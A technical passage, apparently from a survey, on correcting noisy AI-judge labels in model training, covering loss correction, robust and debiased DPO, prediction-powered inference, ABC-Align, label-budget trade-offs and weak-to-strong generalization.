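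With 5% trusted labels on a movie-review sentiment task, gold loss correction had an average error of 24.9% across flip rates from 0 to 100%, compared with 50.2% for training on all the labels without correction and 45.4% for training on the trusted labels alone. The average somewhat overstates the benefit of correction because it includes flip rates above one half, where uncorrected training is bound to fail. In the one test that isolated the effect of estimation error, on images in 100 classes, replacing the estimated matrix with the true one improved the average error by only 0.96 points.

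Correcting labels from a pass-or-fail judge requires estimating only two error rates. Yang and colleagues point out that when the noisy label is an answer, such as the reference solution to a mathematics problem, the possible wrong labels are open-ended and don't fall into clear classes, so there is no fixed matrix of error rates to estimate.

### Finding and replacing suspect labels

Loss correction treats every pass alike, but other methods try to find the individual labels that are wrong. Most of them rely on the delay before a network memorizes wrong labels. Early in training, the network's loss tends to be larger on mislabelled examples, so keeping the examples with small losses should keep mostly correct labels.

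Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks together and has each select the small-loss examples for the other, so that a network's mistakes don't feed directly back into its own training. DivideMix, from 2020, uses the losses to separate examples whose labels are probably correct from those whose labels are probably wrong, and replaces the suspect labels with pseudo-labels for training. Confident learning counts how often a model confidently predicts a class other than the given one, then uses the counts to estimate the error rates and find labels to remove. Researchers developed all three methods mainly on images.

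Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025) explain in *Weed Out, Then Harvest* that selection can reinforce its own errors. A poor first selection trains a poor model, whose losses then guide the next selection. They tested the small-loss rule with language models on TREC, a set of questions sorted by topic. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, 60.2% of the examples the rule selected had correct labels, barely more than the 60% expected from picking examples at random. With 20% replaced, the figure was 81.2%, against 80% for random picking.

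Their alternative, Delora, separates selection from training. It adds two small sets of weights to a language model, one that learns quickly at the start and one that learns only later, and accepts a label if the first set fits it better than the second. On the same two tests, over 99% of the labels it accepted were correct. But Delora uses examples where GPT-4o agrees with the given label as its reference for clean data, and it has GPT-4o relabel the examples it rejects. If the original labels came from a similar judge, mistakes that both models make could pass as clean.

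*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) uses a trusted set to learn a function that rewrites noisy labels. The function uses a network's internal features as well as its final predictions. In reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues replace a suspect reference answer with the policy's most common answer once that answer has stayed the same and become more frequent over several rounds.

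### Preference pairs that may be the wrong way round

In preference data, the typical error is a flip, where the judge prefers the worse of two answers. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of the pair, the judge's $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)$ be the DPO loss for preferring $y_c$ to $y_r$. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compared two adjustments:

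$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing to preference pairs. It stops pushing the policy toward the recorded preference once the policy's implied confidence in that preference reaches $1-\varepsilon$. Robust DPO (rDPO) applies backward correction instead. At a flip rate of 20%, where $J$ is again 0.6, it weights the loss for each pair by 1.33 as recorded and by −0.33 with the preference reversed. A flipped pair therefore pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction than under plain DPO, but correct pairs also push harder and outnumber the flipped ones.

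Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews after flipping 40% of the preferences. A separate sentiment classifier scored the rDPO model's reviews 0.99 on average, as high as DPO on clean data, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised the resulting policy's score from 0.78 to 0.94. In these experiments, the flips were random and their rate was known. The gain was smaller on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, with $\varepsilon$ set to 10%, where rDPO improved a Llama-2 model's win rate by 51% over its starting point and plain DPO improved it by 46%.

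In its review of the field, *PORT* (2026) sorts later variants into three groups: smoothing, filtering out suspect pairs, and giving suspect pairs less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) replaces the single flip rate with a separate reliability for each annotator, much as label models do for labelling functions. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most methods treat a pair as either right or flipped and neglect pairs that carry no real preference. Two equally good programs form such a pair, and the policy shouldn't learn from the judge's choice between them.

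Robust methods can perform worse than standard ones when the labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used DPO to turn health workers' priorities into reward functions. On clean preferences, plain DPO scored 55.0, while two robust versions, DrDPO and DPO-PRO, scored 40.0 and 35.3. At a noise level of 0.3 the order reversed, with plain DPO at 45.0, DrDPO at 54.8 and DPO-PRO at 63.9. A developer therefore needs some idea of the error rate to decide whether to use a robust method.

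### Errors that depend on the example

The corrections above assume that the judge is equally likely to pass any wrong answer. Suppose instead that the 1,200 wrong programs it passes are exactly those with long, confident comments. The overall error rates and the corrected share of correct answers stay the same, so checking them wouldn't reveal the problem. But each of those 1,200 programs now has a label of 1.17, while correct programs average 1. A model trained on these labels learns that wrong programs with long, confident comments are better than correct ones. It would have learned the same from the raw verdicts. Correction rescales every verdict in the same way, so it can't change their order, and here it widens the gap between these wrong programs and the average correct one from 0.10 to 0.17.

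Selecting examples with small losses may not help either. A network can learn early that confident comments predict a pass, and wrong labels that fit this rule then have small losses. Zheng, Han and Yin (2026) note in *EchoAlign* that small-loss selection often fails on such errors.

An experiment in *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how much the assumption matters. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue preferences with two kinds of flipped labels: random flips, and flips that depended on the answers' length and made the data favour shorter answers. Once 20% or more of the pairs had length-dependent flips, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences, did worse than plain DPO. Their own method, GAPO, held up better. It gives less influence to pairs whose preference margin shrinks most when the model's weights are slightly perturbed. But it identifies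 bad labels only weakly. When 20% of all pairs were flipped at random, 30.1% of the pairs in the fifth of the data given the least influence were flipped.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an earlier language model, withstood artificial label noise but got substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the example. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on labels from a half-trained image classifier that was right 40% of the time, a setup that resembles training on an AI judge. Their correction reduced the error only from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% trusted labels, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10%. Patrini and colleagues used forward correction on a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, which raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Ordinary training on 50,000 trusted labels alone reached 75.2%.

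The obvious remedy, separate error rates for each kind of answer, can't be estimated from noisy labels alone. If the judge passes 66% of some kind of program, 60% of those programs may be correct and the judge may have its usual error rates, or it may pass two-thirds of them regardless of quality. Zheng and colleagues describe estimating the matrix of error rates from noisy data as inherently ill-posed because many different error patterns fit the same labels.

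Expert reviews can distinguish these cases in any group large enough to appear in the sample. About 24 of the 200 reviewed answers would be wrong programs with confident comments, all of which the judge passed. If the judge also passes nearly every correct program with such comments, its $J$ for that group is close to zero, and the correction would divide by that number. The judge's verdicts on those programs would then contain almost no information about correctness, and the developer would need labels from another source.

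## Using trusted labels to subtract the bias of noisy ones

Correcting for error rates fails when the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. The developer can instead average the judge's verdicts over all the answers, then subtract the judge's average error on the reviewed answers.

### Correcting an average

The judge passes 66% of the 10,000 programs. In a typical sample of 200 reviews, the experts find 24 wrong programs that it passed and 12 correct ones that it failed. It therefore passed 12 too many, which makes its pass rate in the sample 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 66% gives the true share, 60%. This correction works no matter which programs the judge gets wrong, or why, as long as the experts review a random sample.

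Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. A more general version starts from the experts' estimate and adjusts it:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\,\big(\bar{\tilde y}_N - \bar{\tilde y}_n\big).$$

Here $\bar y_n$ is the share of reviewed answers that the experts call correct, $\bar{\tilde y}_n$ is the judge's pass rate on those same answers, and $\bar{\tilde y}_N$ is its pass rate on the other 9,800. The two pass rates are equal on average, so their difference averages zero and adding any multiple of it leaves the estimate unbiased. This difference, called a control variate, helps correct for chance in which answers were reviewed. If the judge passes 70% of the reviewed answers but only 66% of the rest, the reviewed sample probably has a slightly higher share of correct answers than average, so the experts' estimate should come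 down.

With $\lambda = 1$, which is the full correction described above, the estimate would come down by all 4 points. That is too much. Of the answers the judge passes, 82% are correct, and of those it fails, 18% are. Swapping a failed answer for a passed one therefore adds only 0.64 of a correct answer on average. The best weight is slightly lower still, because the pass rate on the other 9,800 answers has some sampling noise of its own:

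$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,\tilde y)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)} = \frac{0.144}{1.02\times 0.2244} \approx 0.63.$$

| Estimate of the share of correct answers | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | +6 points | 0.5 points |
| Verdicts corrected for error rates | none | 4.4 points |
| Expert reviews alone | none | 3.5 points |
| Full correction ($\lambda = 1$) | none | 3.0 points |
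| Best weight ($\lambda = 0.63$) | none | 2.7 points |

Combining 200 reviews with the judge's verdicts gives a standard error of 2.7 points, which would take about 320 reviews without the judge. Collecting more verdicts would barely help, because even an unlimited number would make the 200 reviews equivalent to only 325.

### The factor-of-two limit

With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each trusted label is worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ trusted labels used alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.385, which gives a factor of 1.63. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can do better with the same random samples of pass-or-fail labels, unless it also models how errors depend on the prompt. It also proves that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is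 right no more often than the model it judges, so debiasing can then at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times out of 100. The judge's ten mistakes do the least harm if it catches all ten of the model's wrong answers and also fails ten correct ones. But then only half of the 20 answers it fails are wrong, so the developer can't tell from a fail whether an answer is wrong, and only experts can settle those cases. The gain is a factor of 1.8. It approaches 2 as the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, and it is smaller if the judge passes some of the wrong answers.

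This matters most for new models that are better than any available judge. The premise fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when there is enough data to train a specialized evaluator, or when a strong model judges a weak one. It also fails in the running example, where the judge is right about 82% of the programs but the model wrote only 60% of them correctly. If a judge makes $k$ times as many mistakes as the model, with $k$ below 1, the limit rises to $2/k$. Here $k$ is 0.45, so the limit is 4.4, well above the judge's actual factor of 1.63.

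In practice, the gains are modest even for good judges. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. The proof assumes that experts review a random sample, so choosing which answers they review could save more labels.

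High agreement between a judge and experts does not guarantee any gain. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts on 90% of them but is worthless. A developer also can't measure a judge's bias on one model and use it to correct the judge's scores for another. Dorner and colleagues show that on yes-or-no questions, a judge can rank models better than itself in exactly the wrong order. This happens if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, because each additional correct answer then disagrees with the judge's. In a less extreme test, labels from Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models. A policy in training changes slightly with every update, so a bias measured at the start can go out of date.

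### From an average to a training loss

The same adjustment works on a loss function. Let $L_n(\theta)$ be the average loss on the expert labels, $L^f_n(\theta)$ the loss on the judge's verdicts for the same answers, and $L^f_N(\theta)$ the loss on its verdicts for the unreviewed ones. The prediction-powered loss is

$$L(\theta;\lambda) = L_n(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(L^f_N(\theta) - L^f_n(\theta)\big).$$

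At $\lambda = 0$, the model learns from the expert labels alone. For any fixed $\lambda$, the loss is on average the same as it would be with true labels.

Unlike a correction for error rates, this one can remove a systematic error that nobody has noticed. Suppose again that the 1,200 wrong programs the judge passes are those with long, confident comments. The judge's verdicts push the model to score such programs highly. About 24 of them are among the reviewed programs. Under full correction, each of these pushes the model the other way with about 50 times the weight of an unreviewed program, so on average the two effects cancel.

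This makes 24 programs represent 1,200, so the correction is noisy and misses any kind of error too rare to appear in the reviews. A large network may also memorize the disputed programs. With the usual logarithmic loss, the combined loss on a disputed program falls without limit as the model's score moves towards the expert's verdict and away from the judge's. The network can keep lowering the loss on about 36 programs without learning anything about the others. Backward correction has the same weakness.

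The variance-reducing algorithm in Christiano's 2016 essay already had this structure. Suppose the true reward $r$ is visible on a random fraction $p$ of attempts, while a proxy supplies a prediction $\hat r$ on all of them. The policy can then train on

$$\hat r + \frac{r - \hat r}{p}$$

when the true reward is visible, and on $\hat r$ when it isn't. For any attempt this averages to $r$, however wrong the proxy is. In the running example $p$ is 2%. A wrong program that the judge passes earns a reward of 1 if nobody reviews it and −49 if an expert does, which averages zero. The policy gets the right reward on average only through rare and very large corrections, and a more accurate judge makes them rarer.

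### Debiased preference optimization

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied full correction to DPO. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss on a pair of answers, $\tilde z$ the judge's preference and $z$ the human one. Their debiased DPO (DDPO) minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ell(\tilde z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w_j\,\big[\ell(\tilde z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big],$$

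where $i$ runs over the pairs that only the judge labelled and $j$ over those with human labels.

The weight $w_j$ deals with a common practical problem. Human labels often come from an existing dataset whose answers a different model wrote, and the judge's bias on those answers may not match its bias on the new ones. The weight is

$$w_j = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

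where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the judge's pairs and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ the one that wrote the human-labelled pairs. If $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is twice as likely to write each answer, the pair counts four times. When the same model wrote both sets, every weight is 1. The weights can become extreme for long answers, because small differences multiply from word to word. If every one of 200 words is 1% more likely under one model, the whole answer is about seven times as likely.

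Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far DDPO's policy falls short of the best one. If the judge and humans disagree on a share $\nu$ of pairs, the error from having only $n$ human labels scales as $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, so a more accurate judge reduces the number of human labels needed. The bound also grows as the reference model's least likely answer becomes less probable. That probability is tiny for long texts, which makes the bound too large to be a useful estimate, though it still shows which quantities matter.

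They also debiased identity preference optimization (IPO), which drops DPO's assumption that preferences follow from differences in a score. IPO maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one from a reference model, minus a penalty for moving away from that model. In the debiased version (DIPO), the policy writes new answers as it trains and the judge compares them with the reference model's. The estimated bias then comes off the judge's win rate:

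$$\hat P(\pi) = \hat P_{\text{judge}}(\pi) - \frac{1}{2n}\sum_j(\tilde z_j - z_j)\big(w_j^{(1)} - w_j^{(2)}\big).$$

The weight $w_j^{(1)}$ measures how much more likely pair $j$ would be if the current policy had written the first answer and the reference model the second. The weight $w_j^{(2)}$ measures the same thing with the policy and the reference model swapped. The algorithm clips extreme values and recomputes both weights at every step because the policy keeps changing.

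If the developer has to estimate which model wrote the human-labelled pairs, DIPO's lasting error depends on the error in that estimate multiplied by the judge's error. If both are 10%, the lasting error is roughly 1%. Xia and colleagues also prove that DIPO's estimate of the win rate has the lowest possible variance, but their proof assumes that the judge's preferences approach human ones as the data grow. A judge that still favours long answers however much data there is would violate that assumption.

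In most of their experiments, they flipped 40% of the preferences at random to imitate a judge and restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. In two others, a weaker language model served as the judge and a stronger one took the place of the humans. Where they tested two sampling temperatures, the table shows win rates at the lower one. Win rates are against the starting model for film reviews and against the datasets' reference answers for the other tasks.

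| Task | Base method | All labels, uncorrected | Debiased | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | DPO | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | DPO | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | DPO | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, model as judge | DPO | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Positive film reviews | IPO | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Summaries | IPO | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
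| Dialogue | IPO | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| Summaries, model as judge | IPO | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

In every row, debiasing beat treating all the labels as equally reliable. But Xia and colleagues did not train a model on the trusted labels alone, so the results don't show whether the judge's labels added anything, and there is reason to doubt that they did. Full correction replaces the variance of a trusted label with the variance of the judge's error. This lowers the variance from 0.24 to 0.18 in the running example, but raises it from 0.25 to 0.40 when preferences are evenly split and 40% of them are flipped. In that second case, the best $\lambda$ would be at most 0.2, and the judge would make each trusted label worth at most 4% more. So DDPO may have come close to the model trained on all true labels mainly because a fifth of those labels was nearly enough.

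The DIPO results are consistent with this. A variant called DIPO+ adds an equally weighted estimate based only on the human labels. This amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 0.5, except that the penalty is relatively weaker. DIPO+ raised the win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 77.6%. An existing version of IPO that trains on a fixed dataset with no correction reached 73.1%, higher than plain DIPO.

### Accepting some bias

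For any unbiased combination, the variance cannot fall below a floor that depends on the number of trusted labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, get below it by letting some of the judge's bias back in. Training moves a model along the gradient of its loss, and ABC-Align combines three gradients:

$$\hat g = a\,g_n + b\,g^f_N + (1-a-b)\,g^f_n.$$

As with the losses, $g_n$ comes from the trusted labels, $g^f_n$ from the judge's labels on the same examples, and $g^f_N$ from the judge's labels on the rest. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = \lambda$ gives the prediction-powered gradient, while $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ uses only the judge's labels. The combined gradient has bias $(1-a)B$, where $B$ is the bias of the judge's gradient, so $b$ affects only the variance.

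Let $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ be the variances of a single example's gradient under trusted and judge labels, and $C$ their covariance. Every unbiased combination has $a = 1$ and a variance of at least

$$\frac{S}{n}, \qquad S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2} = \sigma^2(1-\rho^2).$$

This is the same $1-\rho^2$ that limits debiased estimates of an average. With unlimited judge labels, the weights that minimize the total squared error are

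$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}, \qquad b^* = (1-a^*) + a^*\,\frac{C}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

With these weights, a share $a^*$ of the result comes from the best unbiased combination and the rest from the judge alone. The judge gets more weight when it is less biased and when there are fewer trusted labels.

Estimating the share of correct programs is a simple case of the same problem. In this case, $B$ is 0.06 and $S$ is 0.148, so $a^*$ is 0.83 with 200 reviews and 0.33 with 20. The table gives the typical error, which combines bias and variance.

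| Estimate | 200 reviews | 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Reviews alone | 3.5 points | 11.0 points |
| Best unbiased combination | 2.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Best combination with some bias | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |

Accepting bias gains little with 200 reviews, but with 20 it cuts the error almost in half and gives the accuracy of about 100 reviews. This roughly fivefold gain can exceed the factor-of-two limit because that limit applies only to unbiased methods. But the calculation assumes the judge's bias is known. Twenty reviews estimate it with a standard error of 9.4 points, which is larger than the 6-point bias itself, so a developer with so few reviews could easily choose the wrong weight. Choosing $\lambda$ from a small sample carries a similar risk. Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Mani and colleagues in which prediction-powered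 inference with a tuned weight did worse than trusted labels alone unless the judge was accurate enough for the sample size.

ABC-Align adjusts both weights throughout training. This requires estimating quantities such as the judge's squared bias, which noise in a single batch would inflate, so the method splits the trusted examples in each batch into two halves and multiplies a measurement from one half by a measurement from the other. Noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. For GRPO, the method computes advantages separately from the trusted rewards and the judge's rewards, then mixes the gradients. Mixing the rewards first would give a different result because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation.

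The formula favours the judge in two ways. First, in training, $n$ is the number of trusted labels in one batch, which was 16 in the reward-model experiments. With the example's numbers, a batch of 16 gives an $a^*$ of only 0.28, even if the developer has 200 reviews in total. Second, the formula treats bias and noise as equally harmful, although noise partly averages out over many steps while a consistent bias keeps pushing the model in the same direction. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that keeps a running estimate of the judge's bias and subtracts what remains of it. They prove that the leftover bias shrinks to zero, but the guaranteed rate of progress is very slow, proportional to $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps.

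### What ABC-Align achieved

Frankel and colleagues compared ABC-Align with training on the trusted labels alone, training on all the labels without correction, and PP-SSL, a 2025 method by Shoham and colleagues that minimizes the prediction-powered loss while tuning $\lambda$. In the main reward-model experiment, they trained only the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 80,000 preference pairs. When 1% of the labels were trusted and 20% of the rest were flipped, ABC-Align picked the preferred answer in 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for trusted labels alone.

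Another experiment used DPO on the full model, with 10% of the judge's labels flipped. With 5% trusted labels, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy, PP-SSL 69%, pooling 67% and trusted labels alone 64%. Even when 30% of labels were trusted, training on those alone reached only 68%. In a GRPO experiment on school mathematics, the trusted reward came from checking answers and the noisy reward from a reward model. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of test problems with 5% trusted prompts and 75.2% with 30%, 1.5 to 2 points more than PP-SSL.

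The flips in the reward-model and DPO experiments were random. Accepting bias does the least harm in this case, because random errors leave answers in the right order and the accuracy measure depends only on the order. A further experiment, in which 5% of the pairs had trusted labels, replaced the flips with the preferences of real reward models, which differed from human preferences mainly on features such as length and formatting.

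| Judge | Agreement with humans | Trusted labels alone | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align came first with every judge. In the last row, using an untrained judge raised accuracy by five points over trusted labels alone, which is hard to explain because that judge contains no information about human preferences. Pulling the scorer slightly towards arbitrary labels may have kept it from overfitting the small trusted set. If so, part of the gain in the other rows may also be unrelated to the judges' information about human preferences. ABC-Align also did better with the Qwen judge than with the more accurate Llama one.

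Some of ABC-Align's lead over PP-SSL comes from better tuning. Frankel and colleagues tested fixed weights with 5% trusted labels and 10% of the remaining labels flipped. The best fixed $\lambda$ gave about 67% accuracy, while PP-SSL's automatic tuning reached only 64%. The best fixed weights that allowed bias gave about 69%, and ABC-Align's automatic tuning reached 68%. In this test, accepting bias therefore accounted for about two of the four points between the methods.

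## Training on noisy labels first and trusted ones afterwards

Debiasing methods such as ABC-Align use both kinds of label at every step of training. A simpler approach first trains on the judge's 10,000 verdicts to form a prior, then revises that prior by training on the 200 expert reviews.

### How far trusted labels move a prior

The simplest illustration is again the share of correct programs. Suppose the developer starts from the judge's 66% and gives that figure the weight of 50 reviews. After $n$ reviews that average 60%, the estimate is

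$$\frac{50\times 0.66 + n\times 0.60}{50+n}.$$

| Reviews | Estimate | Typical error with the prior | Typical error of reviews alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64.3% | 5.3 points | 11.0 points |
| 200 | 61.2% | 3.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 60.1% | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

The prior halves the error when there are 20 reviews and makes almost no difference when there are 2,000. The prior's weight matters a great deal. The best weight is the variance of one review divided by the square of the judge's bias, or $0.24/0.06^2 \approx 67$ reviews, so a weight of 50 is close to ideal. A developer who counted each of the 10,000 verdicts as a full review would still estimate 65.9% after 200 real reviews.

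How much a neural network retains from the judge depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and how many of its weights can change, rather than on a single number like this one.

Using the trusted labels last is itself a choice. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) treats the timing as a schedule. If a share $p(t)$ of the data at time $t$ is of high quality, the effective variance of the label noise is

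$$\sigma^2_{\text{eff}}(t) = p(t)\,\sigma^2_{\text{good}} + (1-p(t))\,\sigma^2_{\text{bad}}.$$

In this model, low-quality labels are noisier but not biased. *When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) lets labellers differ in bias as well as variance and price, which describes the judge in the example better.

### Dividing a budget between the two

Sequential training is only worthwhile if it beats spending the same money on one kind of label. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) made this comparison, assuming that a trusted label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small model first trained on each task. Llama-3 8B, a larger model, learned from these labels and then from a separate set of trusted ones. The table gives Llama-3 8B's average accuracy on yes-or-no versions of three common-sense and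 reading tasks.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, up to about $64, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish teaching the task, and should spend the whole budget on weak ones. In the mixed regime, from about $256, weak labels stop helping before the budget is spent, and the developer should spend the rest on trusted labels. At $257, nine in ten labels are still weak, but they account for only about half the spending. In the quality-dominant regime, the developer can afford enough trusted labels to train the model almost fully, and should buy only those. Across five tasks, this regime began at about $1,024. On the three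 tasks in the table, the best mix at that budget still included some weak labels, which accounted for about 4% of the spending.

Accuracy varied by one to three points between random seeds, so the exact mixes are uncertain. More accurate weak labels, from a 4-billion-parameter model, made the mixed regime less pronounced. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%, with little difference between weak and trusted labels.

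The budgets leave out the 8,000 true labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the weak labeller. At $1 each, these would cost more than the largest budget in the table, so the results apply to a developer who already has a cheap labeller, such as an AI judge. The experiment also prices a true label at only ten times a weak one, whereas at Lambert's 2026 prices a human judgement costs at least a hundred times as much as a model's. Cheaper weak labels should make the mixed regime begin at a lower budget, because the developer can then spend very little to buy all the weak labels that help.

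Larger models needed fewer trusted labels. On MMLU exam questions with 70% accurate weak labels, even 1,024 trusted labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten trusted labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so weak labels were never worth buying for it. This fits Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of larger models should buy fewer labels and pay more for each. But Mallen and Belrose call it weak evidence, because the fine-tuning service or GPT-4o mini's earlier training may have made the task unusually easy.

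A more recent comparison favoured quantity. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four small language models to detect hate speech on TikTok. Three of them did better with 25,000 labels from a large language model, which cost $29 in total, than with human labels costing $316. This fits the trend in Mallen and Belrose's experiments, since small models know less about a task beforehand and so have more to gain from extra examples.

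### Training with no trusted labels

Sometimes there are no trusted labels to train on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. When the large model (the student) ends up more accurate than its labeller, they call it weak-to-strong generalization. They measured it as the share of the performance gap recovered:

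$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeller}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeller}}.$$

The ceiling is the performance of the same student trained on true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its labeller, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

Students almost always beat their labellers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, large students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak labellers, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest labellers and over 40% when the labeller and student were closer in size. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, the task closest to alignment training.

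Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained student model often already represents the right answer, so the labels only need to indicate which task to perform. Whether the student also copies the labeller's mistakes depends on how easily it can predict them. To test this, they created sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labeller used only features that the student also had, the student could reproduce the mistakes exactly and improved little. In the most extreme test, they made copying trivial by writing the labeller's verdict into every prompt, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

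Students also copy more of their labeller's mistakes the longer they train. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its labeller, its accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last, because future models may be very good at predicting what human supervisors would say, including their errors.

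### What later work found

Later theoretical work supports the distinction between errors that average out and errors that persist. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found that a student is more likely to improve on its labeller when it learns the labeller's average prediction, without the random variation around it. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly found that, in linear regression, the student can filter out the labeller's random variation, but anything the labeller cannot represent limits what the student can learn.

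The gains can be large in theory. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed simple two-layer networks and found conditions in which the student's error scales as the square of the labeller's, so cutting the labeller's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions the improvement is smaller or disappears.

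Researchers have proposed several reasons why the student can outperform its labeller. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger regularization and early stopping. It adds that a student with the same capacity as its labeller, trained until it fits every label, can still do better if it sees too few labels to reconstruct the labeller completely. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, reproduced the early peak in a mathematical model of image classifiers. With plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo this.

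Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about biased labellers. In their linear model, the student learns from weak labels while a regularizer of strength $\eta$ pulls it toward its original state. Its expected squared error is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_{\text{weak}}^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_{\text{start}}^2,$$

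where $\epsilon_{\text{weak}}^2$ is the squared bias of the labeller and $\epsilon_{\text{start}}^2$ that of the original model. More labels reduce neither term, and changing $\eta$ only shifts the weight between them.

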